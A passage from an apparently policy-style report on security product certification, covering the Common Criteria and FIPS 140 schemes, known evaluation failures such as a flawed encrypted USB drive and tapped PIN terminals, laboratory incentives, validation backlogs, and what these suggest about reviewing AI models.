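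The Security Target did name a relevant threat, that malicious software on the computer might fake a legitimate login. It described that software as guessing passwords, which the drive defended against by locking after too many failures. The lockout didn't protect against an attacker who already had the string and didn't need to guess.

The laboratory, an Australian company called stratsec, was not well placed to notice the flaw. According to the Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009), no developer kit for this drive was publicly available, so the evaluators used an older one and could not test the login and logout functions through the drive's programming interface. They could presumably still type passwords into the login window and see that the right one worked and wrong ones didn't, but a drive with the flaw passes that test.

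The certifiers were strict about other risks. They advised customers to order the drives only in multiples of 20, because distributors might open a sealed carton to fill a smaller order, and to reject any carton with damaged tape. They also suggested opening the case of a random drive to look for a planted recording device. These precautions would not have protected customers from a flaw in software that SanDisk itself put on every drive.

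SanDisk kept a similar boundary for its next generation of drives. The *Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition Security Policy* (2011) excludes every file on the drive's read-only partition, where the earlier model kept its login software, on the ground that these files cannot compromise the module. It puts the chance of guessing a password at 1 in 2¹²⁸, because the module treats any 128-bit value as a possible password. That figure holds only if an attacker can't predict the value the computer sends. Nobody has shown that the later drive had the old flaw, but the calculation would have given the same result if it had.

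Checking passwords on the computer was a common mistake. In 2011 SySS opened another brand's drive, from Trek Technology. As Deeg, Eichelmann and Schreiber (2011), in *Programmed Insecurity*, describe it, the drive handed the login program the stored password, with the first eight characters weakly scrambled, the key to unscramble them alongside, and the rest in plain text. (They don't indicate that this drive had a certificate.)

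More recent FIPS records show the same dependence on code outside the boundary. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, whose author advises the security firm Binarly, compiles the public FIPS 140-3 records and identifies modules that rely on bootloaders (the programs that start a device) and update software outside the certified boundary. Binarly had recently found flaws in the code that U-Boot, a widely used bootloader, uses to check whether firmware is genuine. The flaws were in the code that prepared data for the signature algorithms, which themselves worked.

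### What happens inside the boundary

Inside the boundary, the tests catch some kinds of failure well. Patel gives the example of a Security Target that lists twelve cipher suites, the sets of algorithms a device can use to secure a connection. The evaluator tries each one and finds that the device supports only nine. Another device may accept an old version of a protocol that the vendor claims it rejects. Vendors rarely make these false claims on purpose. They copy them from an earlier product's Security Target, or write them from a specification sheet before the final build exists. When the laboratory finds a mismatch, the vendor corrects the claim or the product.

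Evaluators test other properties less thoroughly because they are harder to test. For example, a network device can answer connections or start them, and both count equally on the certificate. Answering is easy to test because the evaluator's own machine starts the connection and can vary every detail. To test the other direction, the evaluator has to make the device start a connection using whatever commands it offers, and Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device and run them there.

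Some requirements concern what the product does when something breaks, such as refusing to start after a failed self-test. The laboratory often can't trigger the failure from outside the device, so the vendor supplies a modified build that fails on demand, which means it tests something slightly different from the product on sale. Evaluators also check requirements one at a time, and the prescribed tests don't cover interactions between features, such as when a device resumes an old session after the other side's credentials have been revoked.

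Even when a device correctly rejects a login, the reason can be hard to document. If an evaluator enters a wrong password over SSH, the recorded traffic shows an encrypted exchange and a closed connection, but not why the device closed it, so the scheme's reviewers have to rely partly on the evaluator's notes. Vendors also cause delays. Patel describes design documents assembled from marketing datasheets, which explain what a product is for but not how its interfaces behave. These documents go back and forth until the laboratory can use them.

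Cryptography has the most exact requirements, though vendors often take the algorithms from a library and the random numbers from a chip that another company designed. Under NIAP's policy, every claimed algorithm that NIST tests needs its own certificate, and an evaluation stops if that certificate covers a different processor or key size than the product uses. Evaluators also need a large sample of raw output from the source of randomness, sometimes more than the device can store, so Patel used scripts that sent the data to the laboratory in pieces. Proving that a device has erased a key is harder still. Flash memory spreads writes around to reduce wear, so a command to overwrite a key may leave an old copy elsewhere on the chip.

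In the vulnerability analysis for a product evaluated against a Protection Profile, evaluators search public sources for known vulnerabilities that might apply, then test the ideas this gives them. They assume an attacker of "basic" potential, someone with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Governments that insist on certified firewalls have enemies far more capable than that. Buyers probably misread this part of the evaluation more than any other, and may picture skilled attackers spending weeks on the product. Evaluators also search by name, so they can miss an outdated library that the vendor never listed. Patel worked on this part of evaluation least, but public cases support the point. Researchers beat a certified PIN-entry device by attaching a paperclip to its internal wiring through a hole they had made in the casing.

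A basic attacker is also a poor standard because experts can build tools that make a difficult attack easy. The Australian evaluators considered the time and expertise needed to find and exploit a weakness in the SanDisk drive. Finding the fixed string took specialists, but once they had built a tool, opening a drive took a few mouse clicks.

The last of the eight classes concerns the setup guide, which is the customer's only way to reach the evaluated configuration. Evaluators begin by following the guide, and Patel reports missing steps, menus the vendor had since renamed, and mistakes that ended in a factory reset. An administrator without the evaluator's documents would have a harder time. If the guide doesn't tell the administrator to save the settings, some of them are lost when the device restarts.

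Administrators often never see the certified settings, because vendors put them in a separate Common Criteria supplement and customers use the ordinary manual. Patel proposes a command that reports whether the device is in its evaluated configuration. Cryptographic modules have had such indicators for years, and some vendors already supply checking tools.

### Taking the line away from the vendor

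The American scheme now requires exact conformance instead of EALs. The Security Target must include every requirement in its Protection Profile and no others, and the vendor may choose between options only where the profile offers them. Shared profiles were optional in 2004, when Jarvis noted that they hadn't caught on as their designers expected. The 2022 revision of the Common Criteria added exact conformance to the standard.

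The clearest gain is comparable results. Two firewalls certified against the same version of a profile have met the same core requirements, and neither vendor could drop a weak function from the list. A product that lacks a required feature has to change. Patel's examples are an appliance with nowhere to store its own security records and a server that can't perform a type of login its vendor selected from the profile.

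Published tests should also shorten evaluations, because vendors can run them first and fix what fails. Patel estimates that one engineer can check a product against a profile in about a week, far less than it takes to change the product halfway through a contract. The time saving is plausible, but Patel gives no figures for evaluation times before and after the switch to published tests, and says evaluations still take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

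The scheme gave up the option of deeper testing. Under the EAL system, a vendor could pay for a more thorough evaluation and get a certificate that reflected it. An American firewall vendor whose product could withstand expert attackers can no longer show that on a certificate, and Patel advises vendors whose products face such attackers to pay for deeper testing separately. The loss may be small for ordinary products, since the SanDisk drive, evaluated at EAL2+, was also tested only against a basic attacker.

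The other drawback affects products that don't fit any profile. The SanDisk drive conformed to none and, according to its Security Target, didn't belong to any product type that the standard defined. Under its present rule, the American scheme couldn't evaluate such a drive until somebody wrote a suitable profile. Buyers who would have trusted a certificate that leaves out the login program are better off without one. But an agency that needs an encrypted drive then has no evaluation to consult, and new kinds of product are likely to wait longest because a committee has to agree on their requirements first. Patel also mentions that software running on top of another company's system can't meet a profile written for self-contained appliances.

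Exact conformance moves the decision about scope from the vendor to the people who write the profile, who can also get it wrong. If every operating system vendor had conformed exactly to the profile that Microsoft used, buyers would have had comparable certificates that covered only computers with friendly users. However, the profile is public and applies to every vendor, so critics need to get a mistake corrected only once. NIAP issued a ruling on erasing keys from flash memory in 2015 and another on key destruction in 2016, and each applied to the whole product category.

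Reviewers of AI models will have to decide whether "the model" means the weights, the safeguards around them, the tools the model can use, or the service customers use. Tests of the weights without safeguards show what someone could do with a stolen or downloaded copy, but not how well the finished product resists misuse. Tests of a chat service show how well that product resists misuse, but little about the same model when it can run code or work inside the developer's own systems. If a developer cites a filter or a monitoring system as a reason to consider its model safe, the reviewers should test that too, since the USB drives failed in a program that the vendor supplied but excluded from the evaluation. An exact list of requirements will be harder to write than it was for firewalls. Patel notes that profiles work by listing permitted behaviours and testing each one, whereas a machine-learning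 system's behaviour is learned and nobody can list it in full. That makes it more important for the reviewers, not the developer, to decide what the tests cover, and to state next to the result which versions, tools and uses they did not test.

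## Who does the testing and who pays for it

After a profile or a Security Target sets what the tests cover, a laboratory hired by the vendor runs them. According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit of the American scheme for Congress, a vendor could pick any of ten accredited laboratories and negotiate the price. FIPS 140 vendors also pay NIST a fee before government staff review their module, according to Lawlor's *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (2025), a slide deck from the testing laboratory Lightship Security. The agencies that rely on the certificate have no say in which laboratory does the testing.

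### Why an easy laboratory wins business

A vendor wants its certificate quickly and cheaply because sales often depend on it. Every problem the laboratory finds makes more work for the vendor's engineers and delays the certificate. The certificate looks the same whether the evaluators searched hard or barely at all, so a vendor gains nothing in the market by hiring a strict laboratory. A laboratory that finds many problems can therefore lose clients to one that finds fewer. This can happen without any dishonesty, because evaluators always have to stop looking at some point and the client would like them to stop sooner.

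Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, start from George Akerlof's "market for lemons". In his example, a town has 100 used cars for sale, 50 good ones worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car wants to sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. People who buy firewalls are in much the same position, and a certificate could help by showing them which products are good.

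A certificate signals quality only if a good vendor can get it more cheaply than a bad one. If laboratories compete by being lenient, it costs both vendors about the same and no longer helps buyers tell them apart. It can even become a bad sign, because a vendor with a weak product may find it cheaper to buy a certificate than to fix the product. Anderson and Fuloria's example is Ben Edelman's 2006 study of websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe. According to Moore's University of Tulsa lecture *Economics*, 5.4% of the sites with the seal distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all sites. A website seal involves a much lighter check than a laboratory evaluation, though, so the study illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how much it affects firewalls.

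Government employees used to evaluate security products. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a 1970 report by a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware, which recommended that expert staff test a computer system on behalf of the head of the agency responsible for running it. The Orange Book scheme followed this advice and had NSA engineers evaluate the products. The engineers had no client to lose, and a careless evaluation would have put their own government's secrets at risk.

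Government evaluation was slow. A vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the scheme, evaluation often took two to three years, and certified products lagged well behind those on the market. Under Europe's ITSEC scheme, commercial laboratories paid by vendors did the lower-level evaluations, and the Common Criteria kept that model. Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for the change, but they want governments to keep reconsidering it, especially where people other than the system's owner have to rely on the result.

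The evidence that laboratories compete on leniency is mostly testimony. Murdoch and colleagues report, without names or numbers, that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business because of them. Some evaluators and vendors Ferreira and colleagues interviewed saw differences between American and European practice. Patel, the former evaluator, thinks the pressure is strongest in vulnerability analysis, where nobody can prescribe how deeply to search, so the depth depends on how much time the evaluator has left. These accounts agree with each other and with the theory, but none includes data on whether laboratories that find fewer faults win more contracts.

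### The PIN terminal and the paperclip

The fullest case study concerns the keypads on which British shoppers type their card PINs. For *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought two widely used models online, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. Both had passed Visa's security approval, and the Ingenico had also passed what the banks called a Common Criteria evaluation.

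The attack was possible because the banks had chosen to issue a cheaper kind of chip card that couldn't handle an encrypted PIN, which saved them perhaps $1 a card across 70 million accounts. The keypad therefore sent the PIN to the card unencrypted, and the card sent back enough data to make a magnetic-strip copy of itself. Anyone who could listen to that connection could copy the card and withdraw cash abroad and at some British machines.

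Ingenico's terminal had a switch to detect anyone opening the case, a mesh of sensors to detect drilling from behind, and resin covering the processor. But the back had a small compartment for optional expansion cards, which a shopkeeper could open freely. The circuit board behind it had holes a millimetre wide, and one of them carried the signal between the customer's card and the processor. The researchers made a hole in the compartment's plastic wall, pushed a bent paperclip through and touched the connection. The tap left no marks on the outside, and a recorder could fit inside the compartment. The Dione terminal had no such compartment, so they drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and inserted a needle.

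For the BBC programme *Newsnight*, the team tapped a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection. Visa's rules offered manufacturers four ways to pass, such as showing that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per device, and neither terminal qualified under any of them. The Ingenico terminal also failed to meet the banks' Protection Profile, which required it to resist the addition of any PIN-tapping device.

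The researchers then tried to find out who had passed it. APACS, the British banks' trade association, refused to name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it. APACS said non-disclosure agreements covered the evaluations, and that it knew of no credible process "which makes evaluation reports publicly available". GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British Common Criteria scheme, told the researchers that public reports were a condition of international recognition.

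The two answers were compatible because the terminal had never gone through the scheme. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but the report went to APACS, which itself approved the device. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson say in their public summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, that GCHQ had no knowledge of the device. No government reviewer had checked whether the testing was adequate. In February 2008, the international list of certified products included no PIN terminals.

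"Common Criteria evaluated" meant that a laboratory had used the standard's methods and someone in the banking industry had liked the result. GCHQ said it would object only if a company falsely claimed that a device was "Common Criteria certified". Few people outside the field would notice the difference. One of the researchers had seen expert witnesses for the banks tell a court that a terminal was "certified". This mattered to customers because banks often treated the use of the right PIN as evidence that the cardholder had been careless or was lying.

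The researchers had sent their draft to all the organisations involved in November 2007, three months before the broadcast. Visa never acknowledged it, although somebody there downloaded it. Ingenico didn't answer their questions. Verifone, which by then owned Dione, referred them to APACS, Visa and GCHQ. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in service, arguing that tampering was harder than the paper suggested and that criminals had simpler methods. It called the number of compromised terminals minimal. The researchers knew of two criminal cases in which prosecutors accused the defendants of stealing eight-figure sums.

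APACS also said that disciplining the laboratory was a matter for the body that had licensed it. Since APACS wouldn't identify that body, nobody could complain to it.

Nobody outside has seen the laboratory's report, so we can't tell whether it went easy on a paying client or its evaluators didn't think of using a paperclip. Drimer and colleagues also suspect that the requirements were impossible to meet. They describe another attack, which they had not built, in which a criminal slips a thin flexible circuit into the card slot, and they could hardly imagine a countermeasure in a cheap device. If they are right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every terminal on the market. A laboratory that depends on terminal manufacturers for its income would find that hard, and because of the secrecy it never had to explain why it hadn't done so.

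### Other ways to work the system

A vendor or government that expects trouble from one laboratory can choose another, including one abroad. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Britain and Germany objected that the French proposals were insecure. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the French design rather than challenge a laboratory it had licensed, which would have undermined confidence in all its licensed laboratories.

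Anderson and Fuloria also say that the promoters of a national medical database in Iceland chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate its Security Target. Anderson had published criticism of the Security Target, so this is a critic's account. The FIPS 140 programme makes changing laboratories fairly easy. Lawlor advises vendors to make sure they can get the reports and other documents when a validation ends, partly because this "facilitates changing labs". The advice is sensible, since a laboratory may become slow or expensive, but easy switching also means that each laboratory knows its client can leave.

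Some vendors also have specialists write the evidence. Vendors often discover that they need a certificate only after the product is finished, and two of the evaluators Ferreira and colleagues interviewed said that evaluators then sometimes produce evidence on the vendor's behalf. One explained that vendors are "not in the business of writing certification documents". Lawlor lists consulting and documents among the things a vendor can outsource. Hiring a writer is fine, but a laboratory that helps to produce evidence and then judges it is partly checking its own work. A more ordinary problem, according to Patel, is that consultants often write setup guides from specifications without ever following the steps on a real device.

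Some vendors can start selling a product before it is certified. NIST publishes a list of modules that laboratories are still testing, and Lawlor counted 243 on it in September 2025, from about 100 vendors. By his timeline, a module is listed before the laboratory has submitted anything for government review. For some products, the Defense Department accepts proof that validation is in process, so being on such a list has commercial value even though the module may still fail. The national-security purchasing policy also lets agencies defer compliance case by case when the evaluated products don't meet their needs. These rules exist because agencies can't wait for every certificate, and there are no good figures on how often vendors exploit them.

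A vendor can also skip validation and advertise its product as "FIPS compliant". NIST warns about the phrase, but on a government website that few readers of the advertisement will see. The banks' use of "Common Criteria evaluated" exploited the same confusion. Drimer and colleagues proposed that the certification bodies register "Common Criteria" as a trademark and defend it as vigorously as the banks defend theirs. A company that misused the name would then risk losing its website.

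Finally, a vendor can put its own name on a module that somebody else has already had validated. Lawlor recommends considering this to avoid delays, and gives OpenSSL, a free and widely used encryption library, as an example. This is often good for security, because a small company's own encryption would probably be worse. But it makes the list of certificates look more varied than it is, because a buyer comparing two vendors may be comparing two copies of the same module. The encrypted USB drives showed the risk, since one flaw affected several brands that apparently shared a controller.

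### How well the checks on laboratories work

Governments foresaw most of this, and laboratories need a licence to work in either regime. In the United States, a NIST programme reviews each laboratory's competence every year, according to GAO, and the laboratory pays a fee for accreditation. An accreditor can establish that a laboratory has qualified staff and follows its procedures, but it is much harder to establish that the staff stopped testing a particular product too early.

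The most severe sanction against a laboratory is to take away its licence. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost one, even when flaws later came to light in products it had evaluated, and Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none in 2012. The tachograph affair suggests that governments hold back because punishing a laboratory casts doubt on every certificate based on its work and may also drive business to laboratories in other countries. Drimer and colleagues therefore proposed making leniency expensive for the certification bodies, which would pay a reward for every vulnerability that outsiders found in equipment the public has to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The bodies could in turn require vendors to post a bond.

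The scheme's own validators are probably the strongest safeguard, because they recheck each evaluation and the vendor can't choose them. GCHQ told the Cambridge researchers that this involvement counters any race to the bottom. The PIN terminals aren't evidence against this, since GCHQ's validators never reviewed them. But validators mostly see documents. A policy overseer told Ferreira and colleagues that, without design evidence, overseers can't tell a wrong argument from a right one.

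There are also few validators. GAO found in 2006 that their number in the American scheme was falling. Lawlor estimates that about 15 people run the FIPS 140 programme, which reviews work from 23 laboratories. To shorten the wait, the programme planned in October 2025 to give some modules, such as Level 1 software, a narrower "focused review". Those modules may be a reasonable place to save effort, but a narrower review leaves more of the judgement to the laboratory.

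Publication helps outsiders check what a laboratory covered. The public report on the SanDisk drive, for example, states that the evaluators could not test login through the programming interface. But Patel notes that the laboratory's detailed technical report goes only to the scheme. A buyer can learn which requirements the evaluators tested, but not how hard they tried to break the product. Murdoch and colleagues want at least the certification reports for payment systems to be public too, because a customer disputing a withdrawal can't challenge a certificate whose limits are secret.

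Governments have also cut back their recognition of each other's certificates. In September 2012, the committee that manages the recognition arrangement met in Paris and agreed to build it around Protection Profiles that governments, vendors and laboratories would write together. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* records that every nation supported the joint profiles, but two objected to limiting recognition of all other certificates to EAL2. The limit, previously EAL4, was lowered despite their objections. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, the new arrangement replaced the 2000 one on 8 September 2014, and members continue to recognise certificates from before that date.

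The committee's stated aim was to make results repeatable and comparable, but the change also makes it harder for vendors to shop abroad for a lenient laboratory. A vendor can no longer use a foreign EAL4 certificate to claim EAL4 at home unless the product meets a joint profile. Where such a profile exists, its published tests leave the laboratory less room for leniency. However, the limit discounts rigorous foreign evaluations as much as lax ones, and it does not stop vendors from shopping among laboratories in their own country.

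### The case for the laboratories

The critics' examples are all failures, and successful evaluations don't make the news. GAO reported that evaluations uncovered flaws, which vendors then fixed, and led some vendors to improve their development processes. Of the 18 federal agencies that responded, 15 said they had benefited from using evaluated products. Eleven said the availability of evaluated products had helped them decide what to buy, and nine valued the thorough documentation. GAO added that nobody had measured whether the scheme was effective, so the agencies' answers are opinions, though they come from customers.

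Some vendors agree that evaluation improves products. Three of the people Ferreira and colleagues interviewed had seen evaluated products improve noticeably. Two of them were developers, who had less reason than a laboratory to praise the process. One of the three said that the random number generator in Linux had benefited greatly from the testing and review. Vendors also added tests to their own suites to meet the requirements. Lawlor tells clients to expect a strict process with no room for "close enough".

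The laboratory atsec (2006) replied to GAO's audit within weeks. GAO had named four problems: evaluated products that didn't match agencies' needs, vendors who didn't understand the process, a shrinking number of validators, and the lack of any measure of effectiveness. atsec, which has an interest in defending the evaluations it sells, argued that all four could be mitigated and that its own evaluations already dealt with some. Shapiro, who had criticised the Windows 2000 certificate, told GCN (2007) that the scheme was sound and that evaluation was "certainly no worse than any other inspection process", but that it was not cost-effective. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, was harsher, saying the effort was not worth the money.

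Aviation offers a better argument for private evaluators. Aircraft software has to meet a standard called DO-178C, and private companies also do some of that evaluation. The aviation practitioners Ferreira and colleagues interviewed reported much more consistent judgements than their Common Criteria counterparts did. Evaluators get involved from the start of a project and make about three site visits a year. A company that withholds evidence doesn't get the certificate it needs to sell the aircraft. Only eight of the interviewees came from aviation, and five of those were developers. Still, private evaluation seems to work better when the evaluators are in a strong position and the authorities train them to judge alike.

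Certification may also work better when the buyer is in charge. Anderson and Fuloria contrast government purchasing with the market for industrial control systems, such as those that run refineries. A refinery's owner loses money when a control system fails, knows a lot about the equipment, and buys enough of it to make demands. Shell, for instance, agreed to push for one private company's certification in its purchasing. Anderson and Fuloria think regulating the certifiers there would very likely be a bad idea. Their argument depends on a buyer who is both well informed and exposed to the loss. Shoppers with PIN cards were exposed to losses but had no influence. People who might be harmed by a dangerous AI model are in a similar position, and often aren't customers.

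### Three ways to pay for AI review

Under the September accord, each AI company hires its own external auditor. This is the cheapest arrangement to set up, but it has the weakness of the laboratory model without the accreditation, shared requirements or government validators. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations, which the developer would also choose and pay, come close to the Common Criteria arrangement. The Act usefully adds that the regulator would have to revoke an organisation's licence if it missed a serious problem, but a regulator with only two or three licensed organisations might be as reluctant to do this as Britain was over the tachographs. Government testers, such as those at CAISSI, are most like the NSA engineers of the Orange Book because they have no client to lose. However, they depend on a budget and on political superiors, and the Orange Book's two-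 to three-year evaluations show what can happen when there are too few testers. The regulator could also combine these approaches by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the assessor itself. Private experts would then do the work, but a developer couldn't switch assessors after a bad result.

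## How long reviews take and why queues form

Government reviewers don't risk losing clients, but they can examine only a limited number of products at a time. Vendors of encryption modules have often waited longer for a reviewer than the review itself took. The evidence is good because NIST publishes a list of almost every module the CMVP is handling, with the date each one reached its current stage.

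### A module's route to a certificate

A laboratory tests each module first. Once the vendor has a contract and has handed over the module and its documents, NIST can add the module to a list of those under test. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) had 226 entries in early December. NIST calls the list a marketing service for vendors and doesn't know when any laboratory will finish. Lawlor puts the testing itself at two to four months, but more than 60 of the listed modules had been there for 18 months or longer, the oldest since March 2024.

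The CMVP used to discourage vendors from leaving stalled projects on its "In Process" list. In *CMVP Action to Deter Misuse of 'In Process' Status*, Paley (2017) welcomed a new 18-month cap on listings, meant to make vendors finish their projects. Conference slides by French and Cawthra describe automatic removal after that time. Judging by the December list, the CMVP no longer enforces the cap. Since a listing has some commercial value, vendors have little reason to withdraw a stalled project.

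Some modules finish testing but can't be submitted because they are waiting for a separate certification. In its *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026), Geomys reported that version 1.26.0 of its encryption module for the Go programming language had completed all its algorithm and functional tests, but that it couldn't submit the module because NIST had not yet certified the module's source of randomness. The laboratory hadn't asked Geomys for data that NIST's new procedures might require, and as far as the company could tell, NIST had not published those procedures.

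When the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to the CMVP's own list. NIST charges a fee for many submissions and holds those until its billing office receives payment. CMVP staff then check the package for obvious gaps and return a faulty one to the laboratory. A sound package waits until reviewers are free. They read it and send the laboratory one consolidated set of comments. The laboratory answers, with more tests or documents if necessary, and the CMVP checks the answers. NIST calls this exchange coordination. After both sides do a final check, the CMVP assigns a certificate number.

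The table shows how many modules were at each stage on 30 November, according to NIST's published list (2026), which omits nine modules whose vendors prefer not to appear. The last two columns follow two modules that sec-certs tracked, an Intel module that joined the list in June 2025 (*FIPS 140 MIP entry*) and an Amazon module that joined in May 2025.

| Stage | Who has to act | Modules, 30 Nov 2026 | Intel module (days) | Amazon module (days) |
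|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost recovery | Laboratory and NIST billing | 3 | – | – |
| Pending resubmission | Laboratory | 13 | – | – |
| Pending review | CMVP | 13 | 250 | 329 |
| Review | CMVP | 69 | 50 | 25 |
| Coordination, laboratory's turn | Laboratory | 52 | 40 | 9 |
| Coordination, CMVP's turn | CMVP | 19 | 1 | 14 |
| Finalisation | Both | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 172 | 341 | 377 |

Both modules spent most of their time waiting for review to begin. The Intel module waited 250 days for a review that took 50, and the Amazon module waited 329 days for a review that took 25. Two modules are too few to represent hundreds, but they joined the list within two weeks of each other and showed a similar pattern.

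That part of the queue is now nearly gone. Nine of the 13 modules pending review on 30 November had joined it since 28 October. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025, so something other than a shortage of reviewers is probably holding them up.

Laboratories account for a good part of the remaining delay. Of the 172 modules, 65 were waiting for a laboratory to act and 101 for the CMVP. Twelve modules had been waiting for a laboratory's answers since July or earlier, one of them since January. All the modules in review had entered that stage on or after 30 July, about half of them since 26 October.

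### How the backlog grew and shrank

Queues at the CMVP predate the current standard, FIPS 140-3. In autumn 2013, the programme was still finalising modules that laboratories had submitted in January, according to SafeLogic's *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue*, and a government shutdown had just added to the delay. By 17 September 2020, days before the CMVP began accepting FIPS 140-3 submissions, NIST was warning of "a significant backlog" and encouraging agencies to use modules that already had certificates. It repeated the warning in June 2022 (NIST, 2022).

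The move to a new standard, FIPS 140-3, made the backlog worse. In *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, Corsec, a consultancy that guides vendors through certification, counted only 19 completed FIPS 140-3 validations by early 2024. It put the wait for FIPS 140-3 modules at 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024, compared with 393 days for modules under the old standard. For much of this period the CMVP was reviewing modules under both standards.

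In February 2024 the CMVP decided to offer a temporary certificate, later called an interim validation, for modules submitted before that year. It began processing requests in June. The certificates last two years instead of five. atsec is a laboratory whose clients wanted certificates quickly, but its *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) says that interim certificates carry less assurance because the reviewers were less rigorous. Corsec warned vendors that agencies might not accept them.

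People who run laboratories disagree on how much the 2024 measures helped. In November 2024 atsec called the queue "much improved", and the CMVP planned to resume normal reviews in January 2025 at 24 a month. Lawlor, whose firm competes with atsec, said in October 2025 that the measures had not significantly shortened the wait. He counted 236 modules in process that September and estimated that the programme had about 15 people and "shrinking resources". Both accounts may be right, because the interim certificates cleared old submissions while new ones kept arriving. The Intel and Amazon modules still spent about a year on the list, roughly half the wait Corsec reported for May 2024.

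The CMVP told laboratories that it aimed for a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by the middle of 2026. Another government shutdown had just begun. Lawlor reported that the reviewers counted as essential and kept working, but the administrative staff who handle the fees did not. This put submissions at risk of delay even when a reviewer was free.

The list was longer by mid-2026, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 299 modules in process on 23 June. Vendors had good reason to submit that spring, since the last FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to lapse in September and the first interim certificates were reaching the end of their two years. The CMVP then caught up quickly. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* shows 226 modules on 3 August and 196 on 22 August. The total stayed near 200 into November, with 203 on the 9th, and fell to 181 by the end of the month.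 The CMVP missed its mid-2026 target, but it had come close by late November if "queue" means modules that nobody has started to review.

### Working out the present wait

Recent estimates of the wait differ widely. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* says modules wait close to two years before review can begin. FedRAMP (2026) told cloud vendors in July that there was "a big 140-3 backlog", with 285 modules in review and 234 in laboratories. But in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, Archer (2026) wrote of "significant and reliable progress" and expected a module submitted on 19 May to be certified by the end of the year. Archer works for SafeLogic, which submitted the module and sells validated ones.

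NIST's own numbers can settle this with the help of Little's law, a basic result about queues. It holds for almost any system that people or things enter and later leave:

number in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system

If a café has ten customers in it on average and 30 arrive each hour, the average customer stays a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. Little's law gives this figure without anyone timing the customers. The averages must cover a long enough period, and the law works best when customers enter and leave at about the same rate.

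The CMVP's certificate numbers show roughly how many certificates it issues in a year. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) dates number 5098 to 30 November 2025, and atsec's *FIPS 140-3 Testing* dates number 5604 to 25 November 2026, a difference of 506 in about a year. The true count may be slightly lower, because two of the 16 numbers in NIST's list for December 2025 are missing, so 500 is a reasonable figure. The known totals during the year range from 181 to 299 modules, and 240 is a fair guess at the average.

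Dividing 240 modules by 500 a year gives 0.48 years, or just under six months from submission to certificate. With the 181 modules on the latest list, the result is a little over four months. Laboratory testing takes additional time. ABI Research's figure of two years would have been about right in spring 2024, but it is far too long for late 2026.

SafeLogic's module offers a rough check on Archer's forecast. It joined the list in May, when the total was near its peak. If 299 modules were ahead of it or alongside it, and the CMVP completed 500 a year, the wait would be about seven months, ending in late December. According to NIST's list, the module has been in the last part of coordination since 18 November, so the forecast looks reasonable.

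The same calculation gives implausible answers when the rate comes from a short period. Lawlor's slides show seven validations in August and September 2025. At that rate of 42 a year, clearing the 236 modules then in process would have taken more than five and a half years. NIST's records show 23 certificates for those two months. At that rate, the wait would still be 20 months.

The CMVP issues certificates in bursts. It issued five in all of August and nine on 22 and 23 September alone. From August to December 2025 it issued 62 certificates, about 12 a month, and in the following 11 months it used about 490 certificate numbers, or roughly 44 a month. A vendor planning a product launch from the autumn 2025 figures would have been much too pessimistic. The annual average also combines a slow month or two with a fast year, and new modules with rebranded copies of validated ones, which presumably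 need much less review.

At 500 certificates a year, 15 people would each have to finish about 33 modules, or one every seven or eight working days. The CMVP may have hired since Lawlor made his estimate. It had also planned narrower reviews for simple modules, which probably accounts for some of the speed. The certificate numbers don't distinguish between gains from better working methods and gains from reviewing less.

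### The same arithmetic for AI models

Little's law also gives a rough estimate of the workload for a team that reviews AI models. The numbers here are illustrative, because the government has not said how many models it expects to cover. Suppose the six companies that signed the September accord each release eight covered models or major updates a year, 48 in all, and the government uses its full 30 days on each. Then 48 × 30 ÷ 365 is 3.9, so the team would have about four models under review at a time. If each review occupied ten specialists full time, the team would need about 40 specialists. Reviews that took 60 days would double both figures.

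A team that is just big enough for the average will still fall behind, because models don't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one team takes jobs in order, and both the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of the jobs vary at random. The average time from arrival to completion is then

1 ÷ (jobs the team could finish in a year − jobs that arrive in a year)

If 48 models arrive a year, a team that can finish 60 a year would take an average of one month to return a result. A team that can finish 50 would take six months, and would have an average of 24 models waiting or under review. Cutting capacity by a sixth makes the wait six times as long because a team with almost no slack has little capacity to catch up after a busy month. Real reviews are less random than this calculation assumes, so the exact figures would differ, but the effect is general. It also helps explain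 how the CMVP's list shrank by a third in two months in 2026 after years of backlog, since a modest gain in speed can make a large difference once completions exceed arrivals.

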